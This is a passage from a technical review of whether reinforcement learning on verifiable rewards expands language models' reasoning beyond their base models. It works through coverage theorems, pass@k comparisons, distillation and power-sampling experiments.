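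| Round | Success with a fixed reference | Success with a reset after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

From a starting probability of zero, every entry would be zero.

Four rounds with resets give exactly the same policy as one round with $e^\beta = 9^4 = 6{,}561$, so in this ideal setting, resetting the reference is another way of weakening the penalty. The penalty in DeepSeek's run was already weak. Its coefficient of 0.001 corresponds to $\beta = 1{,}000$, and $e^{1000}$ is about $10^{434}$. The correspondence is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards, but a factor that large would make even a solution of probability $10^{-100}$ almost certain. The penalty was therefore hardly what limited that run.

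The ideal update, however, requires the reward of every possible output, while a training run only has the rewards of the outputs it samples. Repeated online updates help by making successes more common in the samples. In the example with resets, a thousand rollouts contain on average one success at the start, 9 after the first round, 75 after the second and 422 after the third. A run that took all its rollouts from the base model would still average one success in a thousand.

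### What a run never samples

Suppose that a run visits a problem 200 times with 16 rollouts per visit, or 3,200 rollouts in all. If the success probability stays at $10^{-3}$, the chance of seeing at least one success is 96%:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-3})^{3200} \approx 0.96$$

The chance of sampling at least one success is 27% when the solution's probability is $10^{-4}$, and only 3% when it is $10^{-5}$. With resets and $e^\beta = 9$, the ideal update would raise a solution's probability from $10^{-5}$ to above one half in six rounds, but 97% of runs would have no success to start from. Raising the 3% chance to 96% would take about 320,000 rollouts on this one problem.

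Luck still matters when there are many problems. Out of a thousand problems with a success probability of $10^{-5}$ per rollout, about 31 would produce a success within 3,200 rollouts each. A single success may not be enough, because if the update only doubles the probability, the chance of another one in the next 3,200 rollouts is still 6%. But the probability could keep rising on a few of these problems, so a large run can be expected to solve some problems that looked hopeless beforehand, even if it only amplifies what the model could already produce.

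Tests of the base model have the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its success probability could still be as high as about 0.00037 at 95% confidence. A solution with a probability of 0.0003 has a 9% chance of never appearing in such a test, but a 62% chance of appearing at least once in 3,200 training rollouts. Ordinary sampling during training may therefore have been able to solve a problem that the base model never solved in testing.

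### Theorems about coverage

Coverage is the term theorists use for how much probability a base model gives to good outputs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by the largest factor by which the desired policy $\pi^\star$ exceeds the base model:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

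This factor is roughly the number of outputs one has to draw from the base model to get a good one. If the base model solves a problem with probability 0.001 and the ideal update makes success certain, the factor is 1,000.

The analysis counts the outputs a learner must generate separately from those it must have scored. The lower bound concerns generation. In the hardest cases, a learner must either get scores for at least an eighth of all possible outputs or generate a number of outputs that grows with the smallest of three quantities: $C_{\text{cov}}$, a quantity that grows exponentially with the number of features describing an output, and one that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The proof uses a problem with a single good response that the learner has to find. The learner can search blindly through the possible policies, which takes exponentially long when there are many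 features, or sample from the base model until the response appears.

Poor coverage does not have to increase the number of scores needed. The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many outputs from the base model but at first requests scores only when the features of a new pair of outputs differ enough from those it has already scored. The number of scores then depends mainly on the number of features, the strength of the penalty and the desired accuracy. This would help if each score required a laboratory experiment, but it matters less for mathematics and code, where checking is quick and generating the rollouts takes most of the effort.

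These results assume that the features are frozen, that the policy is a softmax of a weighted sum of those features, and that this family of policies contains the best one. They also assume that the learner can find out about outputs only by sampling them, so they don't cover a learner that can look up the answer elsewhere, such as in a book. The bound is not proven for deep networks whose features change during training, though it can serve as a guide.

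*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) finds a similar limit for policy-gradient training. In the paper's setting, each problem has a single correct response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, so uniform guessing succeeds with probability $k^{-N}$. If the base model gives the correct response a probability $\alpha$, the number of scored outputs needed to make that response nearly certain grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the base model does no better than guessing, the number can grow like $k^N$, and in the worst case no other algorithm with the same reward and base model does much better.

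The paper describes such responses as outside the base model's support, but their probabilities are tiny rather than zero, so the result is about effective support (sense 4). Assuming one correct response also makes the barrier look higher than it is for most real problems, where a solution can be worded in many ways.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trace coverage back to pretraining. For a data distribution $\pi_D$ and a trained model $\hat\pi$, they define

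$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Coverage is measured by the share of responses drawn from the data distribution to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their probability in the data. A smaller share means better coverage. Good coverage has been proved necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The claim for algorithms like GRPO is weaker, that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

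They also show that learning to predict the next token improves coverage as a side effect, although the usual training loss doesn't reliably measure that improvement. In one of their experiments, on reasoning about graphs, the model's KL divergence from the data kept falling while its coverage sometimes got worse, so a model can improve at next-token prediction while becoming less useful to sample many times.

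This account of pretraining assumes that the data distribution $\pi_D$ gives good responses a reasonable probability. Without that assumption, it offers little hope that pretraining will provide coverage. This part of the theory comes closest to the view that the training distribution limits RL. But $\pi_D$ is the idealised source of the training texts, not the finite collection itself. A solution can be missing from the collection (sense 1) and still have good coverage, because the model has learned the patterns that produce it.

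### Learning that carries over between problems

In a real network, the same weights produce the outputs for every problem. If a small update with learning rate $\eta$ reinforces output $y$ on problem $x$ with advantage $A$, the probability of another output $y'$ on another problem $x'$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

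The dot product measures how much the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is positive, reinforcing $y$ also makes $y'$ more likely, even if the model has never sampled $y'$. If it is negative, reinforcing $y$ makes $y'$ less likely.

Training on easier problems can get past the limit on sampling. Suppose that a solution needs five steps and that the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The full solution then has probability $10^{-5}$ and a 3% chance of appearing in 3,200 rollouts. An easier problem that needs only one of these steps has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts. If training on such problems raises the probability of each step to 0.3, the probability of the full solution rises 243-fold to $0.3^5 = 0.0024$, and 3,200 rollouts are almost certain to contain a success. The solution to the hard problem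 is then in the effective support, even though the hard problem contributed to no update. A curriculum, which mixes in easier problems or starts with them, uses this effect.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that whether a model learns a task can depend on whether it trains on easy examples. In the paper's task, the input lists the links of two chains of $n$ points in any order and names a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write down intermediate points, but the reward depends only on its final answer.

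When a fixed share of the training examples are easy, meaning that they start close to the end of their chain, the model learns to follow the chain link by link in a time that grows with $n^2$. It can then do so from any starting point, including ones much further from the end than any in training. If every training example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of $n$ away from the end, the model's outputs barely change for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

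Rewards are still common when training fails in this way, because there are only two possible ends and an untrained model is right about half the time. But a long walk that keeps jumping between the chains is almost equally likely to finish at either end, whatever its first steps were. The reward therefore gives almost no indication of which steps were good, so the model may learn nothing even from many successes.

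The proof covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention and exact gradients. It requires the model to start with a slight preference for moving forward along a chain, and RL then turns this weak basic skill into a reliable procedure. The theorem does not show how a model could first acquire the skill.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained an ordinary language model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of arithmetic equations at different levels of difficulty. On level 15 problems, the model scored 52.9% after training only on level 15 and 96.2% after training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15. It scored 91.6% after training on levels 1 to 10, which included no problems as hard as the test. Training only on very simple problems did not work, although in the theorem easy examples alone are enough. The experiment shows that learning carried over to harder problems,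 but because it only compares training sets, it can't show whether level 15 was outside the starting model's effective support.

### When a final answer can teach the steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, ask when a reward for the final answer leads a model to the right sequence of steps. They assume that the model already has every primitive skill and only needs to learn which one to use at each step. What matters is a quantity they call the task-advantage ratio. For skill $j$ at step $t$, it is

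$$\rho_{t,j} = \frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{the model uses skill } j \text{ at step } t)}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{the model uses another skill at step } t)}$$

The average update makes the model more likely to use the skill at that step if the ratio is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose a model solves the 1,013 puzzle in 1 of 50 attempts when it begins with 7 × 11, and in 1 of 2,000 when it begins any other way. The ratio is 40, so the update strongly favours beginning with 7 × 11, even though the model received no direct feedback that this step is right.

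The positive theorem requires the correct skill at every step to have a ratio of at least $1 + \alpha$, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$, and every other skill to have a ratio below 1. This must hold for the starting policy and for every policy at least as likely to choose the correct skill at each step. The number of updates needed then grows with the square of the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor, rather than exponentially. It is also larger when the model starts with a lower probability of choosing the correct skills.

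The condition holds when each mistake makes success less likely. For example, if the model has an even chance of recovering from any wrong step, $\alpha$ is at least 1 however long the solution is. The condition nearly fails for parity problems, in which the model must identify which of $d$ bits determine whether the answer is odd or even. Every wrong selection of bits still gives the right answer half the time, and choosing correctly for one bit helps only if every other choice is also correct. If the model starts by choosing at random, $\alpha = 1/2^{d-1}$, which is about two in a million for 20 bits.

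Training can also settle on the wrong procedure. In one example, a model faces two equally common types of problem and uses one of two skills, A or B, at each of two steps. It can't adapt its choice to the type of problem. Using A twice solves both types, using B twice solves only the first type, and mixing the skills solves neither. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing A at each step. Choosing A at one step succeeds with probability $p$, because the other step must also be A. Choosing B succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$, because the other step must be B and the problem must be of the first type. A therefore has the advantage only if $p$ is above 1/3, and below that training favors B, even though using B twice solves only half the problems.

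With $p = 0.3$, the model initially solves 58% of the first type and 9% of the second. Training leads it to choose B every time, so it solves every problem of the first type and none of the second, and average success rises from 33.5% to 50%. The ideal update would have treated each type separately and improved both. The model loses the ability to solve the second type because the same weights control the choice for both types. A better starting model would have avoided this loss.

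Barzilai and colleagues train only on successful rollouts and sample until they have enough of them, so their count of updates excludes the sampling needed to find the first success. They also assume no KL penalty. Most importantly, their model cannot acquire a new primitive skill, so the theorem is about composition. A composed procedure may be new as text (sense 1) and may solve problems that the base model practically never solved (sense 4), but every step was already available to the base model.

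### Partial rewards and information from outside

If the check can grade each step, the search is much shorter. A six-digit combination lock has a million settings, but if it clicks whenever a digit is right, a thief needs at most sixty tries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a similar result for policy gradients: when the reward indicates after each token whether the response is correct so far, the worst-case number of scored outputs grows like $Nk$ instead of $k^N$. The base model then only has to give a reasonable probability to each correct next token, not to the complete response. In their synthetic experiment, problems with an initial success probability near zero did not improve under final-answer rewards but did under step-by-step rewards. Foster and colleagues obtain a related reduction for learners that explore token by token, provided the best policy can be represented by a model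 that generates one token at a time.

The theorem assumes that the step-by-step check is always right. Forms of partial credit that are easier to build can be misleading. Suppose the reward for the 1,013 puzzle depends on how close the result is to the target. The expression 7 × (12 × 13 − 11) gives 1,015 and gets almost full credit, while 7 × 11 × 12 + 13 gives 937 and gets less. Yet swapping 12 and 13 in the second expression solves the puzzle, and the first has a quite different structure from the solution. A perfect check would avoid this problem, but whoever builds it has to know which steps lead to a solution, so part of what the model learns comes from the check.

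Tools and environments can provide information that is in neither the base model nor the reward. A model that is unlikely to guess the expression for the 1,013 puzzle may be quite likely to write a program that searches for it, and RL can make the model more likely to write that program. Error messages from a compiler or proof checker similarly add new facts to the text on which the model bases its next attempt. The coverage theorems then apply to the chance of success with the tool, which may be far higher than the chance without it.

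Fine-tuning on a written solution $y^\star$ can raise its probability without the model having to sample it first. In the simple case, the push on the solution's score is $1 - \pi(y^\star)$, compared with an average of $\pi(y^\star)(1 - s)$ under the policy gradient. For a solution with a probability of $10^{-5}$, the supervised push is about 100,000 times stronger. When a stronger model, the teacher, supplies the solutions, this is distillation. A base model trained this way starts RL with coverage that came partly from the teacher, so a comparison that starts from such a model measures only what RL adds after distillation.

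## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct way to find out what RL added is to sample many outputs per problem from the model before and after training, then compare which problems each version solves at least once. This tests effective support (sense 4), and only for the number of samples drawn. It can't show whether a solution was missing from the training data or is new to the world. It also can't detect a new method for a problem the base model already solved another way, because pass@k counts solved problems, not methods.

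### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and images. For mathematics, they used pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The RL versions came from an open project, SimpleRLZoo, which had trained them with GRPO on school and competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. For code, they used two public models trained on programming exercises, and for images, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on geometry problems. Both versions of each mathematics model got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers drew 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

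With one attempt per problem, the RL models scored higher than the base models on all of these tests. As the number of attempts $k$ grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, many of them in physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$, or roughly 24 problems. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models trained with stronger RL recipes, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 at $k = 1$, but the base models still overtook them at larger $k$.

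Such curves can cross when RL makes a model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts, and RL produces a model that solves seven of them in 90% of attempts and the other three never. At one attempt, the RL model scores 63% and the base model 5%. At 128 attempts, the RL model scores 70%, its maximum, while the base model has almost certainly solved all ten. The measured success rates changed in a similar way. After RL, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of zero.

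On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about fifty programming problems, one RL model solved 19 of the 23 that its starting model had solved, plus one that the starting model had not.

RL-trained models sometimes match or slightly exceed the base model at large $k$. In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with six different RL algorithms on 2,000 competition problems. On 821 held-out problems, the base model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts, and the six RL models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. On the MATH500 test, all six finished slightly above the base model. The shorter training therefore appears to have hardly changed coverage. A clear loss appeared only with longer training. Between steps 150 and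 450 of the GRPO run, the share of held-out problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, while accuracy at one attempt rose from 25.1% to 28.3%.

The base model stayed ahead at large $k$ even after Yue and colleagues adjusted the sampling temperature. An RL model's outputs vary less than its base model's at the same temperature, which could have explained the gap. They raised the RL model's temperature (from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC 2023) until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, and this improved its results slightly at large $k$.

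### Did the base model already contain the solutions?

Yue and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from these results, that all the reasoning paths of the RL models are already present in the base models. Their further evidence is a perplexity test. The perplexity of an output $y$ with $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

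A perplexity of 1.2 means that the model assigned the tokens a geometric average probability of about 0.83. For two AIME 2024 problems, the researchers sampled 16 responses each from the base model and the RL model and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The perplexities of the RL model's responses were at the low end of the range for the base model's own responses, so the base model assigned relatively high probability to the RL model's text.

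Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is also a poor measure of whether the base model could have produced a solution. A solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a perplexity of 1.11. If the one token that carries the decisive idea instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13. An average over that many tokens can't distinguish a solution that the base model would often write from one that depends on a single choice it almost never makes. The list of solved problems is better evidence, since it records what the base model did produce.

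### Gains and losses, question by question

A model's average pass@k can also stay the same when the set of problems it solves changes, for example if it gains ten problems and loses ten. Wu and colleagues therefore checked each question separately. They counted a question as gained if only the RL model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the base model did. They tested the models on mathematics, science, programming, logic and short factual questions, with up to 8,192 samples per question.

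| Model after RL | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but the evidence of a net loss is strong for ProRL and Skywork and weak for Phi-4 and OLMo. If RL changed nothing, chance would still make some questions look gained and others lost, in about equal numbers. A split of 48 gained to 175 lost is far too uneven for chance to explain. Phi-4's split of 16 to 23 could easily be chance, since 39 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in three. OLMo's split is only a little less likely to occur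 by chance.

Some of the gains may also be due to luck, though others look real. Of ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gained questions, 39 were outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues took solutions written by two stronger models and measured their perplexity under the first ProRL model and its base model. On lost questions, the solutions always had higher perplexity under the RL model. On AIME 2024, for instance, the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On gained Olympiad problems, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. RL had made this kind of solution more likely on the gained questions and less likely on the lost ones, as one would expect if the counts reflected more than chance.

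### ProRL and the tasks a base model never solves

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) designed ProRL to show the opposite. They suspected that earlier experiments, mostly confined to mathematics, had stopped too early for the models to explore much. So they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles, with a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically reset. Their paper, *ProRL*, reports that the trained model solves some tasks that the base model never does.

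Wu and colleagues tested such tasks again with more samples. The tasks come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle generators with automatic checkers. They also found a problem with the checking, because ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data and usually wrote its answers in the required form, while the base model often didn't. The base model might write a fraction in typesetting code or leave out the spaces between digits. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and used a program to clean up such answers before checking them. Some of the cleaning was generous. When an answer to a task called boxnet listed several values where only one belonged, the program kept the first. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved at one attempt and at the largest number of attempts tested.

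| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest $k$ | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| arc_1d | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
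| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

The base model can solve every puzzle in the dice task, but its chance of success on each attempt is low. With four attempts per puzzle, it solves none and ProRL solves 82%, which on its own would suggest that RL had added a new ability. But the base model solves 48% with 1,024 attempts and 100% with 8,192. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points of a network must get different colours, RL raised the share of hard puzzles solved in one attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, though, the trained model solved no puzzles that the base model could not.

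The advantage remained on three tasks: 20-vertex graph colouring, arc_1d and boxnet. On graph colouring, it would probably disappear with somewhat more attempts. The base model solved 41% of the 20-vertex puzzles at 1,024 attempts and 90% at 4,096, roughly as expected if it solved each puzzle about once in 2,000 attempts. At that rate, it would solve nearly all of them within 10,000. On arc_1d, which requires inferring a rule that transforms a row of digits, the gap narrowed from 13 points at 512 attempts to 11 at 2,048.

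Boxnet, a planning task, is the best case for a real expansion. ProRL's lead over the base model grew from 7 points at one attempt to 15 at 16,384, and the last doubling of the budget added only about 1.3 points to the base model's score. If each further doubling added as much, the base model would need more than 30 million attempts per puzzle to reach ProRL's present 49%. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. ProRL may have learned to combine steps that the base model could already do some of the time, which would be composition, in line with the theory of learning from final answers. Or it may follow the answer format better in ways that the cleaning didn't fix, which would hardly be a new ability.

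The base model eventually outscored ProRL on leg counting and family relationships. ProRL's score on leg counting reached 30% by the second attempt and stayed there through all 1,024 attempts. When an RL model fails a puzzle of this kind, it seems to fail on almost every attempt.

### Learning from written solutions

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models derived from it, one trained with RL and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on text from that stronger model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k measured. They conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns, whereas RL is bounded by what the base model can do.

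Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until each group contains both right and wrong answers. Both methods started from the same model, again Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used the same dataset, DeepMath-103K. At 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning kept or widened coverage on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO narrowed it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of the problems at one attempt and the fine-tuned model 36%. At 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 67%, the base model 63% and the DAPO model 55%.

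Supervised fine-tuning also made the model fail some problems it could solve before, so such losses aren't peculiar to RL. On Minerva, fine-tuning gained 28 problems and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. But DeepMath-103K comes with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so the fine-tuned model could learn from a much stronger model's reasoning, while DAPO needed only the final answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of outside information than for a weakness specific to online updates.

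DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with RL, which complicates the contrast between distillation and RL. If its solutions teach a small model something new, the reason may be R1's much larger base model or the RL that followed. Distilling R1 can't separate the two, so the claim that distillation expands what a model can solve while RL does not holds for these small models but leaves open where R1's solutions came from.

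### Lucky answers

Most of these mathematics tests check only the final answer, which is a serious weakness at large $k$ because a model can reach the right answer by chance. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly be right at least once in 8,192. A model's wrong answers aren't spread evenly over that range, but the example shows that a success at $k = 8{,}192$ may require little reasoning. The answer to a family-relationships puzzle is a single word such as "aunt", so the base model's 100% on that task is weak evidence that it can work out the relationships.

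The base model is also more likely to reach a correct answer by luck, because a model that varies its answers has more chances to guess right than one that gives the same answer nearly every time. Wu and colleagues found that final answers were more concentrated after RL in every model they compared on this point. Some of the losses they counted may therefore be correct answers that the base model had only guessed.

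Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@k mainly because it counts correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning. In one of their examples, an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square and misplaces the point where the diagonals cross, but still gets the right answer, 480. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct.

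There was too much reasoning to check by hand, so the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, as the judge. It checked each solution three times, and they reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with DAPO-32B, its RL version, on five mathematics tests. The base model caught up on pass@k, as usual, but the RL model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected.

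The other three tests gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model solved most problems properly within a few attempts, so RL had little room to improve it. On Minerva, the RL model showed no improvement, perhaps because it had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer can favour sound reasoning. Let $p$ be the chance that a rollout's reasoning is sound, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of rollouts, the average GRPO advantages are

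$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, sound rollouts get an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. The update favours sound reasoning whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, although nobody checks the reasoning during training. But it only amplifies sound reasoning the model already produces, because if $p$ is zero there is no sound rollout to reinforce. Flawed reasoning also declines slowly. In the researchers' own DAPO run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time after 180 steps, yet a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

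Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they looked at questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, and 24 had at least one valid chain of reasoning. For the RL model, the figure was 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid reasoning for five of the six hard problems they could judge for the base model and four of six for the RL model. These numbers are small, and it is easy to read solutions too leniently. One of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct examples reaches the right answer, 73, through two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905, so the difference between them is still correct.

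Coding problems provide a stronger test because a program is unlikely to pass unit tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up there too. Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result from the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, who report a lasting advantage on recent programming problems at up to 1,024 attempts. When Wu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model on the same benchmark with 2,048 attempts, the advantage was gone, with the RL model solving 63.4% of the problems and the base model 64.1%.

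The judge in CoT-Pass@K may fail correct solutions for being short, because its instructions list missing steps as an error. That would put the base model at a disadvantage, since 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged about 1,400 tokens per response on five mathematics tests in Wu and colleagues' measurements, compared with about 5,000 for DAPO-32B. Repeating the check three times doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Wen and colleagues have shown that pass@k overstates what base models can do on AIME, but their results don't establish that RL gave the model reasoning the base model never produces. The base model's CoT-Pass@K also rises with $k$, and on the easier tests it catches up with the RL-trained model's.

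### Better answers without training

If RL mostly raises the probability of good outputs the base model can already produce, a better sampling method might achieve the same without updating the model. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling from the power distribution, in which the probability of each complete output is proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, an output that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses only the base model's own probabilities, with no reward or answer key.

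Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model opens a solution with A 44% of the time and always continues in the same way. The other 56% of the time it opens with B, followed by one of two equally likely continuations, so each of those solutions has a probability of 28%. With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives A a weight of $0.44^2 = 0.194$ and B a weight of $2 \times 0.28^2 = 0.157$, so A is the more likely opening. At a temperature of 1/2, the weights are $0.44^2 = 0.194$ for A and $0.56^2 = 0.314$ for B, so B is more likely. The power distribution favours openings that lead to one very likely solution over openings that lead to many unlikely ones.

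Computing the power distribution exactly would mean adding up over all possible outputs, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a stretch of text, picks a random position in it and has the model write everything after that position again. If the rewritten part is more likely than the old one, the program keeps it. If it is less likely, the program keeps it with a probability of

$$\left(\frac{\pi(\text{new part})}{\pi(\text{old part})}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

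when it samples the rewrite from the unmodified model. With $\alpha = 4$, a rewrite half as likely as the old text survives one time in eight. After several such rounds, the program adds the next stretch and repeats the process.

Power sampling came close to the accuracy of GRPO training on MATH500, and it did better on programming problems, which the GRPO model hadn't trained on. It also solved more problems than the GRPO model when each had many attempts per problem. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the main finding, that sampling alone recovers a substantial part of the gain from RL. It also found that power sampling improves a model that has already had RL, though by less. The gains from sampling alone are strong evidence for amplification on these tests, because the weights never changed.

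*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result on harder problems, comparing power sampling with GRPO, an RL method, on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, but GRPO reached 84.4%. On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain over choosing the most likely token each time. Long solutions seem to be part of the reason. With power sampling, 22% of AIME responses contained no final answer within the limit of 8,192 tokens, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling. A longer limit might have helped.

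The researchers then tested which token choices accounted for the RL model's higher accuracy. At each step, their program compared the most likely next token under the base model with that under the RL model. If the two matched, the next token was sampled from the base model as usual. If they differed, the program used the RL model's most likely token. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. RL had thus changed a small number of token choices that greatly affected accuracy, and these changes would mostly not show up in an average such as perplexity.

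One of these decisions was the first word, which was "Alright" in the RL model's solutions. When the researchers made the base model start with "Alright" and generate the rest on its own, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, and the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts rose from 30% to 35%. Its weights had not changed, so a model's effective support depends on how its answer begins as well as on the number of samples. An RL model that beats its base model at some $k$ may partly have learned an opening that a person could have supplied.

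With 256 attempts per problem ($k = 256$), the mixed method also solved more of the AIME problems than the RL model did, 67.5% compared with 61.4%. A control that mixed complete responses from the two models, with the same accuracy at one attempt, solved 61.5%. The loss of variety that came with RL was not necessary for the useful decisions it taught the model.

A rise in pass@k also doesn't prove that the model learned something from its rewards. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method whose target is the base model's own power distribution. A modest amount of this training increased pass@k, even though it would be expected to narrow the outputs. The target depends only on the base model's probabilities, so the training added no new information about which answers were right.

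### From small public models to frontier runs

Every comparison above uses models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the cost of RL. The controlled runs were also short. The longest one that Yue and colleagues carried out themselves used about 460,000 rollouts (450 steps of 1,024), while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. Coverage shrank as Yue and colleagues' run went on, which gives little reason to expect that more steps of the same training would widen it. But a bigger model starts with higher success rates on hard problems, so it would produce correct rollouts to learn from on more of them.

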